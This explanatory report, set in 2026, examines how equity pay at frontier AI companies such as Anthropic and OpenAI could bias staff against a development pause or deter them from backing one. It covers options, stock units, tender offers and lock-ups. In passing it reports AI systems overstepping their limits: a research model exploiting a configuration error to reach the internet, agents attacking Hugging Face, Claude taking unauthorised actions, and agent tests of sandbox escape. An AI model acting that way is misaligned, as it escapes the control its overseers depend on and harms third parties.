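# Employee Equity at AI Companies and the Incentive to Oppose a Development Pause

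## Background: what a pause is and why staff pay bears on it

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They pay their staff in cash and equity, which is any pay whose value rises and falls with the company's. The equity is often worth more than the cash. A development pause is a deliberate halt or delay in training or releasing more capable models for safety reasons. Investors value these companies for the models they expect them to build next, so a pause could lower the value of the staff's equity. The same staff would have to carry out a pause, and some of them are the people most likely to ask for one. This became a practical issue in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own work and Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time.

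### Kinds of pause

People use the word "pause" for several different things, and they differ in what they cost a shareholder.

In a delayed release, a company withholds a working model from customers. Anthropic did this with its Mythos model. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by Tech Trenches, cites an October post in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A company that delays a release loses sales and some of its lead, but its research can continue because its engineers can still use the finished model.

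Halting a training run stops development of the model. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its sealed research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, OpenAI repaired them, and on 1 October it restarted reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks in August on models meant for release, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes its statement that its largest planned run "remains on hold".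 Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called the August pause OpenAI's first for safety reasons.

A unilateral pause is one company's pause while its rivals continue. Anthropic's delay at the end of 2026 is a clear case. On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its general abilities from a very large body of data. The delay will last at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining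 Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is partial. Amodei said that smaller internal research continued and will recover some of the lost time, and that the delay will grow if the safety work is still unsatisfactory in January (UA.News, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese-language explainer).

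These labels overlap. "Delayed release" and "halted training run" describe what stops, while "unilateral" means that rivals continue, so OpenAI's September halt was also a unilateral pause.

A coordinated slowdown, which several companies or governments adopt together, has not yet happened. The closest thing to one came on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed it within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that it remained to be seen whether they agreed on what "slow" means. No shared limit had followed by the end of November. OpenAI wrote at that time that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control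 Question*, 2026).

If rival developers agree to slow down together, a court could treat the agreement as a cartel under competition law. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out a five-step design for a pause: developers test their models for dangerous capabilities; a developer whose model fails the tests pauses certain work; the other developers hear of it and pause related work; researchers study the capability and put precautions in place; and work resumes only once it meets a safety threshold. In the mildest version, the scheme is voluntary and relies on public pressure.

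The companies prefer the word "pacing". Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", only that companies take adequate time to make models safe and let outsiders confirm it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants much stronger limits, defines pacing in *How to pace the US frontier* as controlling when AIs above a set capability level are developed within a jurisdiction. A staff member can sincerely favour pacing in Amodei's sense and oppose a pause, so a count of people who want AI to "slow down" is weak evidence of how many would accept a halt.

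### Equity, valuation and conflict of interest

Equity comes as shares, options to buy shares at a fixed price, or units that turn into shares or give a claim on profits. With each, the holder gains when the company's value rises and loses when it falls.

A company's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. A listed company's share price changes throughout the trading day, but a private company's is set when investors buy a block of shares and stays the same until the next such sale. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that it sold shares at $83, trading opened at $111.50, and the price then slipped to around $99. A hypothetical employee with 10,000 shares would have seen their value go from $830,000 to $1,115,000 and then down to about $990,000 within hours,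 though only on paper, since insiders usually may not sell straight after a listing. If a pause is announced, staff at a listed company can see how the share price responds that day, while staff at a private company have to guess until the next share sale, months later.

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a person's private gain could distort a judgment made on others' behalf, whether or not it does. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its case without anyone having to prove that the shares would have swayed the verdict. An engineer who tests a new model for dangerous abilities also makes a judgment on others' behalf, because the public will live with the result and cannot run the test. If that engineer holds equity, a finding that training should stop may cost the engineer money. Company leaders can have far more money at stake. Amodei and his six co-founders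 together own about 10 percent of Anthropic, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price.

### What staff can do about a pause

Executives announce pauses, but employees below them carry out much of a pause. When Anthropic paused some training in the summer of 2026 after its model Claude took unauthorised actions, it moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet set criteria before going back. Someone inside the company has to judge whether a team has met them. Anthropic's winter delay also depends on internal judgment, because it lasts until the company is satisfied with its own security and alignment.

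Outsiders can check little of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or will see the day pretraining begins. The best outside evidence is that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, one reader asked whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead. That reply depends entirely on staff being willing to speak, and equity may give them a financial reason not to.

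Staff can also leave, and where they go affects what companies do. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices drew them, and that "almost without fail" those companies then take more interest in the practice. He is a chief executive describing his own recruiting and gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible in a field where a few thousand people have the relevant skills. Competition for staff can also work against a pause. Engineers who want to train the next model can move to a rival that is still training, and a leader who fears losing them has a reason not to stop.

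Staff can go public. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that his post drew more than 150 million views and attention from lawmakers. That same week Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow its development, perhaps together with other labs, and Amodei's first essay followed that Saturday. The timing suggests a link but proves little about cause. Amodei gave other reasons, which were that AI had begun to speed up the building of AI and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company with no part in the task they were working on.

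Finally, staff can resist their own leadership by refusing to work on a particular model or by organising. In July, more than 1,000 employees across the major companies petitioned for a mechanism to slow development. But employees who expect a pause to cost them money can also press their leaders to end it early, with the same power to resign or complain as colleagues who want it extended.

### The situation at the end of 2026

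Until the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic were both private companies that had filed confidential paperwork to list, and both faced public warnings from their own employees. Anthropic has since become the first listed company of its kind, while Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. His reason implies that outside shareholders make caution harder. Amodei took the opposite view on the day Anthropic listed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him saying that the money strengthened the company's resolve and that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure". Anthropic had been more guarded in its prospectus, where it warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it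 revenue.

Neither company was simply following a rule when it paused. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, committed it to pausing development once a model reached the "Critical" level, and the company cited preliminary evidence of that when it paused in August. Anthropic had once promised to stop training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but it weakened that promise in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its winter delay was therefore a choice. When a pause is a choice, the opinions and interests of the people inside the company matter more.

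On 30 November both companies went further in their statements. Amodei proposed laws to limit the pace of development, and said Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help build stronger ones. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. The next day Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied for the AI Futures Project that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard for an international agreement. So the heads of the leading companies now accept the case for going slower, and the remaining disagreement is over how much slower, and whether anyone should stop before the others do.

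### Two forms of the question

Equity could stand in the way of a pause in two ways. It may bias its holders, making them less likely to conclude that a pause is right. It may also deter people who have already reached that conclusion from acting on it, because doing so could cost them money.

Two researchers may see the same worrying test result and both say nothing. One finds an innocent explanation for it, and would have looked harder if she owned no shares. The other thinks training should stop but keeps quiet because his shares are going to pay for his house. They look identical to an outsider, but their cases call for different evidence. To detect bias, one would compare what people with and without stakes conclude from the same facts. The effect of financial cost would show in what people who already say a pause is right do when it threatens their money. A promise to compensate staff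 for value lost in a pause would plainly help the second researcher. It would help the first only if she took it into account while she was still weighing the result, and she may have other reasons for optimism, such as years of work on the model and colleagues she trusts.

Bias is hard to establish in any one person, because someone with no shares could make the same arguments against pausing. Amodei holds that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave a common form of the reasoning in numbers. Suppose things go well with about 80 percent probability if your company builds the technology quickly, but only 60 percent if a rival does. Stopping alone then lowers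 humanity's chances of a good outcome. This argument depends almost entirely on the gap between 80 and 60, that is, on how much safer one's own company is than the others, and nobody can measure that gap. Every founder and employee has some reason to think well of the company they chose, and equity adds a financial one.

How much a pause would cost staff depends heavily on whether other companies pause too. If one company stops alone, its staff bear the loss while rivals catch up. A coordinated pause would leave the companies in roughly the same order, and Amodei argued in September that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An employee who opposes a unilateral pause but supports a coordinated one may be protecting their equity, or may believe that pausing alone would give the lead to someone worse.

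## How shares, options and profit units tie pay to company value

How much an employee loses when a company's value falls depends on the kind and amount of equity they hold. Anthropic pays its staff in stock options and restricted stock units. OpenAI paid for years in profit participation units, which it has since replaced with ordinary stock. Google and Meta pay in publicly traded shares.

### Options

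An option lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price, which the company sets when it grants the option. If the share's value rises above that price, the holder can buy the share for less than it is worth and gain the difference. If the value falls below the exercise price, the holder leaves the option unused and gets nothing.

Anthropic's early staff have gained so much because their exercise prices were low. According to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, the options outstanding at the end of 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents. The average for options granted in 2024 was $1.30. An employee who received 10,000 options at that price could pay $13,000 for shares worth $830,000 at the November 2026 offer price of $83.

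Under the usual American rules, when an employee exercises options, the gap between the shares' value and the exercise price counts as taxable wages that day, even if the employee sells nothing. Incentive stock options, a variant with its own conditions, postpone ordinary income tax until the sale, but the alternative minimum tax, a parallel calculation, can still apply to the gain. At a private company, the employee may owe tax on shares that nobody will buy yet.

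This can turn a moderate fall in price into a severe loss. Suppose the employee above exercises all 10,000 options at $83, keeps every share, and owes half of the $817,000 gain in tax, roughly the rate for a high earner in California. After the tax and the cost of exercise, she is ahead by about $408,000. If the price drops 40 percent before she sells, her shares are worth $498,000, but she still owes the same tax and is ahead by only $76,500. She can use the loss to offset later investment gains, but it barely reduces the tax already due on her wages. Someone who exercised shortly before a pause would have an unusually strong reason to dislike the pause.

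### Restricted stock units

A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to give the holder a share once they have met certain conditions. The holder pays nothing for the share, so the unit has some value as long as the share does.

At a listed company, the main condition for receiving shares is time. Private companies often add a second condition. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that Anthropic employees had to complete a period of service, four years for most awards, and that the registration statement for the company's stock-market listing had to take effect. The second condition exists because American tax law treats the full value of a delivered share as wages. If a company delivers shares before anyone can sell them, employees owe tax but can't sell the shares to pay it.

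Until the listing, an Anthropic employee could have completed part of the service period without receiving any shares from these units. Such an employee had reason to worry about anything that might delay the listing, including a long pause. A short pause turned out not to matter, since Anthropic listed despite its winter delay, at a price above the range it had first set.

Researchers at Google DeepMind receive restricted stock units in Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta's AI researchers receive them in Meta. When the units vest, employees can sell the shares the same day, except during blackout periods around financial results, and put the money into something unrelated to AI. Most of the shares' value also comes from advertising and other businesses that would continue through a pause.

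Alphabet's shares carry some exposure to other AI developers. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, by Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, lists Google among the buyers in the private share sale that accompanied Anthropic's listing, and NDTV Profit reported that Alphabet was about to become Anthropic's largest shareholder. A DeepMind researcher who keeps her Alphabet shares therefore indirectly owns a small stake in a rival. If Anthropic paused alone, she would lose a little on that stake but might gain through Google's own models.

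### OpenAI's profit participation units

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so it had no shares to give its staff. Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law at UCLA, described its solution in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*. Around 2019 OpenAI set up a partnership owned by the nonprofit, the employees and some early investors. The partnership created an operating company, in which Microsoft later invested. The nonprofit kept control of both.

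Employees held their interest in this structure as profit participation units, or PPUs. Sherwood News, drawing on the pay-tracking site Levels.fyi, described PPUs as a substitute for stock units and options that worked much like a "profits interest". A profits interest is an established form of pay that usually gives the holder a share of the business's gains after the grant date.

OpenAI's operating agreement warned investors that the company might never make a profit and had no duty to make one, and that they would be wise to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation". In practice, employees got cash for a PPU only when an investor bought it, at a price that followed OpenAI's valuation. New hires could not sell any units during their first two years. After that, they could sell only if OpenAI arranged a sale and let them take part.

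PPUs differed from shares because their profits were capped. Chan Loui said that OpenAI limited what both investors and employees could earn, that Microsoft's limit was 100 times its investment, and that the company could set lower limits for later investors. For employees the limit was, at least for a time, ten times the units' value at grant. A new hire granted $2 million in PPUs could therefore receive at most $20 million. If the units grew thirtyfold, the excess would go to the nonprofit.

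A holder far above the cap had little to lose from a pause. If her units had grown thirtyfold and the company then lost 40 percent of its value, they would still be worth eighteen times their original value, and her claim would still be capped at $20 million. Few employees could have been in that position. OpenAI was valued at $157 billion in late 2024, when Chan Loui spoke, and at about $500 billion a year later. The units of someone hired at the lower valuation had roughly tripled, ignoring dilution from newly issued units. She was still far below the cap, so her units behaved like shares.

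OpenAI abolished this arrangement on 28 October 2025, when it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told members of the company's online forum that the change removed the biggest obstacle to progress, access to computing power, because the new company could raise money more easily, according to OpenAI's summary of the talk. The restructuring also removed the caps, so employees, investors and the nonprofit foundation now all hold regular equity that grows in proportion to the company (Transformer, *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*).

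Press accounts give the new division of ownership but not the rate at which PPUs became stock, so an outsider cannot work out what any one holder gained. The conversion did remove the caps, which had set a limit, even if a distant one, on how much an employee could gain from further growth.

### Vesting and the cliff

Equity usually vests, meaning the employee comes to own it in instalments, typically over four years. Many companies also set a cliff, a minimum stay before the first instalment, and anyone who leaves before then gets no equity.

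The options that Anthropic gave its finance chief, Krishna Rao, when he joined in 2024 are a clear example of pay tied to company value. He received 14 million at an exercise price of $1.30. A quarter vested after one year and the rest were to vest monthly over the next three years, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each monthly instalment is about 292,000 options, worth nearly $24 million at the offer price. His salary, which rose to $850,000 in December 2025, is about $71,000 a month.

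Vesting cliffs have been getting shorter. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic two months before reaching his cliff, told Axios that staff there must stay six months before any equity vests (Axios' *Scoop*). OpenAI has reportedly dropped its cliff.

Suppose an employee receives a $4.8 million grant that vests evenly over 48 months, or $100,000 a month. If she leaves after four months, she keeps $400,000 without a cliff and nothing with one. With a six-month cliff, $600,000 vests at once after six months, and with a one-year cliff, $1.2 million vests on her first anniversary. If she sees something alarming in her fourth month, she can resign from a company without a cliff and keep what she has earned, but a cliff gives her a large reason to wait and say nothing until the date has passed.

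Removing the cliff helps only with those first months. An employee who leaves the same company after a full year still forfeits $3.6 million. Many technology companies also make new grants every year or so, each with its own vesting schedule, so long-serving staff can always have several years' worth of unvested equity.

Former employees normally keep their vested equity, though OpenAI's exit agreements put this in doubt until 2024. Because the equity's value still depends on the company, a researcher who resigns to campaign for a pause may lose some of her own savings if the campaign succeeds.

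### How large the stakes are

Anthropic has published the most about its employee equity, because a company must disclose its finances before it lists. Its prospectus gives totals for all staff and individual figures for senior executives. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* reports that at the end of September 2026 staff held options on 1.77 billion shares, with an average exercise price of $2.91, and stock units for another 1.03 billion. Together these cover about two and a half times the 1.127 billion shares sold in the offering (Anthropic, 2026).

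Journalists calculated the widely quoted average of $44 million per employee from disclosed figures, multiplying the 2.8 billion shares by $83 to get $232 billion and dividing by 5,300 employees. Fore (2026) gives this average in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*. It is misleading because it leaves out shares that staff already own and counts equity they have yet to earn. It also ignores the cost of exercising the options, although at $2.91 a share that takes off only about $5 billion.

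None of Anthropic's stock units had met their service condition by the day of the listing. About 61 percent of the gain on the options had vested by the end of September. If the same proportion held at the offer price, employees would have to stay to receive roughly $140 billion of a net $227 billion, or three-fifths. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four in five of its staff joined after that, when the cheapest options were no longer available.

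How the money divides among individuals can only be estimated. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, calculated that about 5,100 employees, or 96 percent, hold more than $1 million, and that around 600 hold more than $100 million (IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*). If Hill is right, those 600 people have at least a quarter of the total. Sacra, a research firm, put only about 2,800 current and former employees above $1 million, partly because it counted only vested equity and assumed a lower valuation. Both figures come from models and cannot be checked against the prospectus. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* makes the same point about every such count of new millionaires.

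The figures for executives are firmer, but annual pay is a poor measure of their stake. Anthropic reported that Amodei earned $17.96 million in 2025, including $654,167 in salary and about $13.3 million, or 74 percent, in stock units and options. The company counted the stock units at $9.26 million, their value when it granted them in June. By December, Financial Express reports, the same units were worth $30.3 million. At the offer price they were worth about $142 million.

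Junior staff also receive equity. In May 2024, Anthropic advertised an administrative job managing calendars and expense claims at $140,000 to $190,000, and described equity as "a major component of the total compensation". At the end of June, the company had granted about $26.8 billion of stock pay that it had not yet recorded as an expense, around $5 million per employee based on its September headcount. Its earlier accounts understate how much of its pay was equity. Anthropic recorded $2.2 billion of stock pay for the first half of 2026, but nothing for the RSUs, because it did not yet consider a listing probable.

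OpenAI, which remains private, has published far less. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI completes its restructuring into a for-profit Big Tech goliath* (2025), a newsletter summary, put the employees' stake at 26 percent after the restructuring, the same as the foundation's. OpenAI valued the foundation's stake at roughly $130 billion, which implies that the employees' stake was worth about as much at the time. Altman reportedly took no equity, although he has invested in companies that do business with OpenAI. If he ordered a pause, employees who refused to go along with it might therefore have a direct financial reason that he lacks.

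Alphabet and Meta report the cost of stock pay for their whole workforce without separating out their AI researchers, so there is no comparable figure for those researchers.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also provides for Class E shares, which have no economic rights and give employees other than the co-founders votes on a few limited matters. A pause would change the value of an employee's options and units, but not the value of her Class E votes. A majority of the board answers to a trust whose members the company describes as "financially disinterested".

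### What a 40 percent fall costs three holders

Suppose three employees each hold equity worth $3 million on paper, and investors then cut their valuation of the AI business by 40 percent. To keep the comparison simple, assume all three are fully vested, none sells before the cut, and there are no taxes.

Ana holds 100,000 options at a company that works only on AI. The share price is $100 and her exercise price is $70, so each option is worth $30 if she exercises it today. Ben works at the same company and holds 30,000 stock units. Chloe holds shares in a large public company that earns most of its money outside AI. Assume that AI accounts for 20 percent of that company's value and that the other 80 percent does not change.

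| Holder | Before | After the fall | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: options, exercise price $70 | $3,000,000 | $0 | $3,000,000 |
| Ben: stock units | $3,000,000 | $1,800,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Chloe: shares, 20 percent AI | $3,000,000 | $2,760,000 | $240,000 |

Ana loses her entire paper gain because the share price drops to $60, below her exercise price. Her options might still be worth something if they have years left to run, since the price could recover. She would also gain the most if the price rose instead. A 40 percent rise would add $4 million to her options, $1.2 million to Ben's units and $240,000 to Chloe's shares.

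Chloe's result depends heavily on the assumption that AI makes up 20 percent of her company's value. If it made up half, she would lose $600,000. She would lose even more if investors decided that weaker AI would also hurt the company's search engine or advertising.

When the share price falls 40 percent, an option holder loses a fraction of their gain equal to 0.4 × S ÷ (S − K), up to the whole gain, where S is the share price before the fall and K is the exercise price. The fraction rises as K approaches S, and the holder is left with nothing if K is above 60 percent of S. Few of Anthropic's staff are in Ana's position. With an average exercise price of $2.91 and a share price of $83, the average option holder there would lose about 41 percent of the gain, almost the same proportion as Ben loses on his units.

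## Tender offers and stock-market listings

Employees of a private company usually need its permission to sell their equity, so an employee can hold equity worth millions of dollars and be unable to spend any of it. In a tender offer, the company arranges for a buyer to purchase vested equity from staff at a set price, typically over a few weeks, and each employee decides how much to sell, if any. After a stock-market listing, shares trade daily, although a lock-up prevents insiders from making most sales for the first few months. Selling equity before a development pause reduces how much of an employee's money the pause can affect.

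### How a tender offer works

In a tender offer, the company first agrees on a price and a total amount with a buyer. It doesn't have to look for the highest bidder, and it usually takes the price from its most recent funding round. *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024) reports that in OpenAI's December 2024 sale, SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, offered $210 a unit for up to $1.6 billion of equity. The price matched the $157 billion valuation at which OpenAI had raised money that October.

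The company then decides who may sell. OpenAI let current and former staff sell if they had received their units more than two years earlier. About 400 people qualified, when OpenAI had more than 2,000 employees. It also capped each person's sale at $10 million, which spread SoftBank's money over more people and stopped the largest holders from cashing out completely. Holders had until 24 December to decide whether to sell. US rules require tender offers to stay open for at least 20 business days, which gives staff time to get tax advice, but they must decide without knowing what the next price will be.

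Staff may offer more than the buyer has agreed to take. OpenAI's eligible holders could sell $2 billion of equity, up to $400 million more than the buyer would take. OpenAI put current employees first and let each of them sell the full $10 million. Former employees would divide the remaining money, with a guaranteed minimum of $2 million each. If current staff had offered $1.4 billion and former staff $400 million, the former staff would have shared the remaining $200 million and sold about half of what they offered. Other companies reduce everyone's sales by the same proportion. OpenAI's method gives staff a reason to stay, because they lose their priority if they resign.

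When staff offer fewer shares than the buyer wants, the fixed price does not rise to attract more sellers. The buyer gets fewer shares, and staff keep the equity they do not sell.

The buyer in a tender offer can be an outside investor or the company itself. Outside investors will pay only what they think the company is worth, so a pause would probably lower their price or drive them away. A company with enough cash could buy employees' shares during a pause at whatever price it chose. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on its employees' shares in August 2026 and had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September.

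### The sales at OpenAI and Anthropic

The table lists the main sales since the start of 2024. A dash marks a term that the company has not announced.

| Company and date | Valuation | Amount | Cap per person | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2024 | over $80 billion | – | – | investors led by Thrive Capital |
| OpenAI, December 2024 | $157 billion | up to $1.6 billion | $10 million | SoftBank |
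| OpenAI, October 2025 | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | $30 million (reported) | outside investors |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | $852 billion | about $7 billion | – | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $61.5 billion | – | $2 million, and 20 percent of holdings | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | $350 billion | $4.66 billion | – | outside investors |

The sale led by Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was pending when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and closed in early 2024.

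Accounts of OpenAI's October 2025 employee share sale conflict. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*, citing Bloomberg, reports $6.6 billion in sales at a $500 billion valuation. Wallstreetcn's *Pre-IPO Cash-Out* (2026) dates the same sale to October 2024, but OpenAI was then worth $157 billion. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors that month, so the writer may have confused the two transactions. The $500 billion figure also fits OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, when the company valued a 26 percent stake at about $130 billion. About 75 people reportedly sold the maximum of $30 million each in the share sale, which would total $2.25 billion, or about a third of the shares sold by value.

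OpenAI planned its latest employee share sale in March 2026, during a $122 billion funding round, and completed it in August at the March valuation. Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* suggested that OpenAI was in no hurry to list, since the sale let staff get cash without a listing.

Anthropic's first buyback was small. Maginative's *Anthropic Launches First Employee Share Buyback at $61.5 Billion Valuation* reports a price of $56.09 a share, open to people who had worked there at least two years. Anthropic later split its shares, so that price is equivalent to $5.61 today. An employee who sold the full $2 million gave up shares worth almost $30 million at the November 2026 offer price.

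### Why Anthropic's staff kept their shares

For its 2026 tender offer, Anthropic lined up outside investors to spend $5 billion to $6 billion and lowered the minimum service requirement to one year. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) noted that the $350 billion valuation was "pre-money", meaning it excluded the new investors' cash. Including the $30 billion Anthropic raised in February, the valuation was $380 billion.

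Staff sold less than those investors were ready to buy, leaving between $340 million and $1.3 billion unspent. They sold 179,883,540 shares at $25.9136 each, according to IBTimes UK, which cites Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic has not said how many people were eligible or what caps applied, so limits on individual sales may explain some of the gap. But Outlook Business had reported that the final size would depend on how many eligible employees took part, which makes reluctance to sell the more likely explanation.

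Another comparison suggests that staff preferred to hold. At the end of June, holders' vested options were worth about $50 billion more than it would have cost to exercise them. If the shares were then worth the $58.90 that investors had paid in the last private funding round, staff still held close to 900 million vested options, about five for every share sold in April. The estimate is rough because some options vested after the sale and some sellers were not employees.

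Staff had good reason to think the price was low. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026) reported on 15 April that investors had offered to invest at more than double the valuation used in the staff sale, and that Anthropic had so far resisted. Augment, a marketplace for private-company shares, argued that Anthropic had chosen the lowest of three available valuations. Augment makes money from trading at the higher prices, but later events supported its view. At the November offer price, the shares sold in April were worth $10.3 billion more than their sellers had received.

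Employees who kept their shares were betting on growth and had more to lose from a pause than those who sold, but they didn't necessarily oppose one. An employee might have kept her shares to defer taxes, or because she expected to give them away later.

### Anthropic's listing and its lock-up

Anthropic set its offer price at $83 on 18 November, above its announced range of $70 to $78. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*, the shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and fell to $82.79 by 25 November. They rose to about 45 percent above the offer price in early December.

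The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported in August that Anthropic might let existing shareholders sell in the offering. In the end only the seven co-founders did. Each sold 3,378,378 shares, for a total of 23.65 million shares worth about $1.96 billion. That was a little over 1 percent of their combined stake.

Other staff could start selling once trading began. A normal lock-up bars insiders from selling for a set period, often six months, and then ends on a single day. Anthropic released its insiders' shares in stages instead:

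- Employees, officers and directors other than the co-founders could sell up to 10 percent of their covered shares from the first day of trading.
- They may sell a further 35 percent after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026, early next year.
- The largest release, of up to 3 billion shares belonging to many kinds of holder, follows the results for the first quarter of 2027, or comes on 17 May at the latest.
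- The co-founders must hold most of their shares until the results for the third quarter of 2027, or for 365 days if that comes sooner. They may sell up to 29 percent from about May.

The first-day allowance came to about 315 million shares, worth $26 billion at the offer price, or more than five times what staff and others had sold in April. The number of employees who used it is not public. The shares fell as much as 10 percent before the market opened on the second day, and Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* attributed this to fear of insider selling. But shares in other AI companies were falling too, so the drop is poor evidence that staff were selling. Outside investors with small stakes can begin selling on 15 December, when up to 303 million more shares become eligible for sale, according to *Anthropic Aktie*, a German market report.

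Holding through a lock-up can cost staff money even if no pause occurs. Cerebras, which makes AI chips, listed in May 2026 at $185 a share. A strategist quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* said the stock stopped falling at around that price, but dropped again at the end of September as insiders became free to sell. By early November, The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* had described the fall as bad news for employees who had kept their shares.

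### The unusual plan for later staff sales

After the two early releases, most Anthropic employees will be able to sell shares only under a 10b5-1 plan, named after a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule. Employees commit in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date, and the sales go ahead regardless of what they learn later. Large technology companies usually require such plans only for senior executives and bar other staff from trading around financial results. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees can set up a plan only during a five-day window each quarter. The SEC requires at least 30 days between setting up a plan and the first sale, and Anthropic is extending that to 60 days for many staff.

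Teresa Greenip, a wealth manager who advises Anthropic employees, said the arrangement could make it easier for executives to talk openly with staff about matters that affect the share price. A possible pause is one such matter. If staff cannot trade on what they hear, executives can discuss a worrying test result with far more of the company before announcing anything.

Staff cannot respond to news of a pause by selling immediately. Suppose Anthropic announced a long halt the day after a window closed. An outside shareholder could sell within seconds, but an employee without a plan would wait nearly three months for the next window and then another 60 days, about five months in all. An employee who had already scheduled her sales would be better placed, although a minimum price in her plan could block those sales if the share price fell. Staff who foresee this have another reason to oppose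 an announcement, or to schedule regular sales well in advance so that they depend less on the share price.

### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026, before Anthropic's listing, but has not gone public. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* that finance chief Sarah Friar told staff in August that the company would list in 2027, or earlier if its growth held up. By December the target was the first half of 2027.

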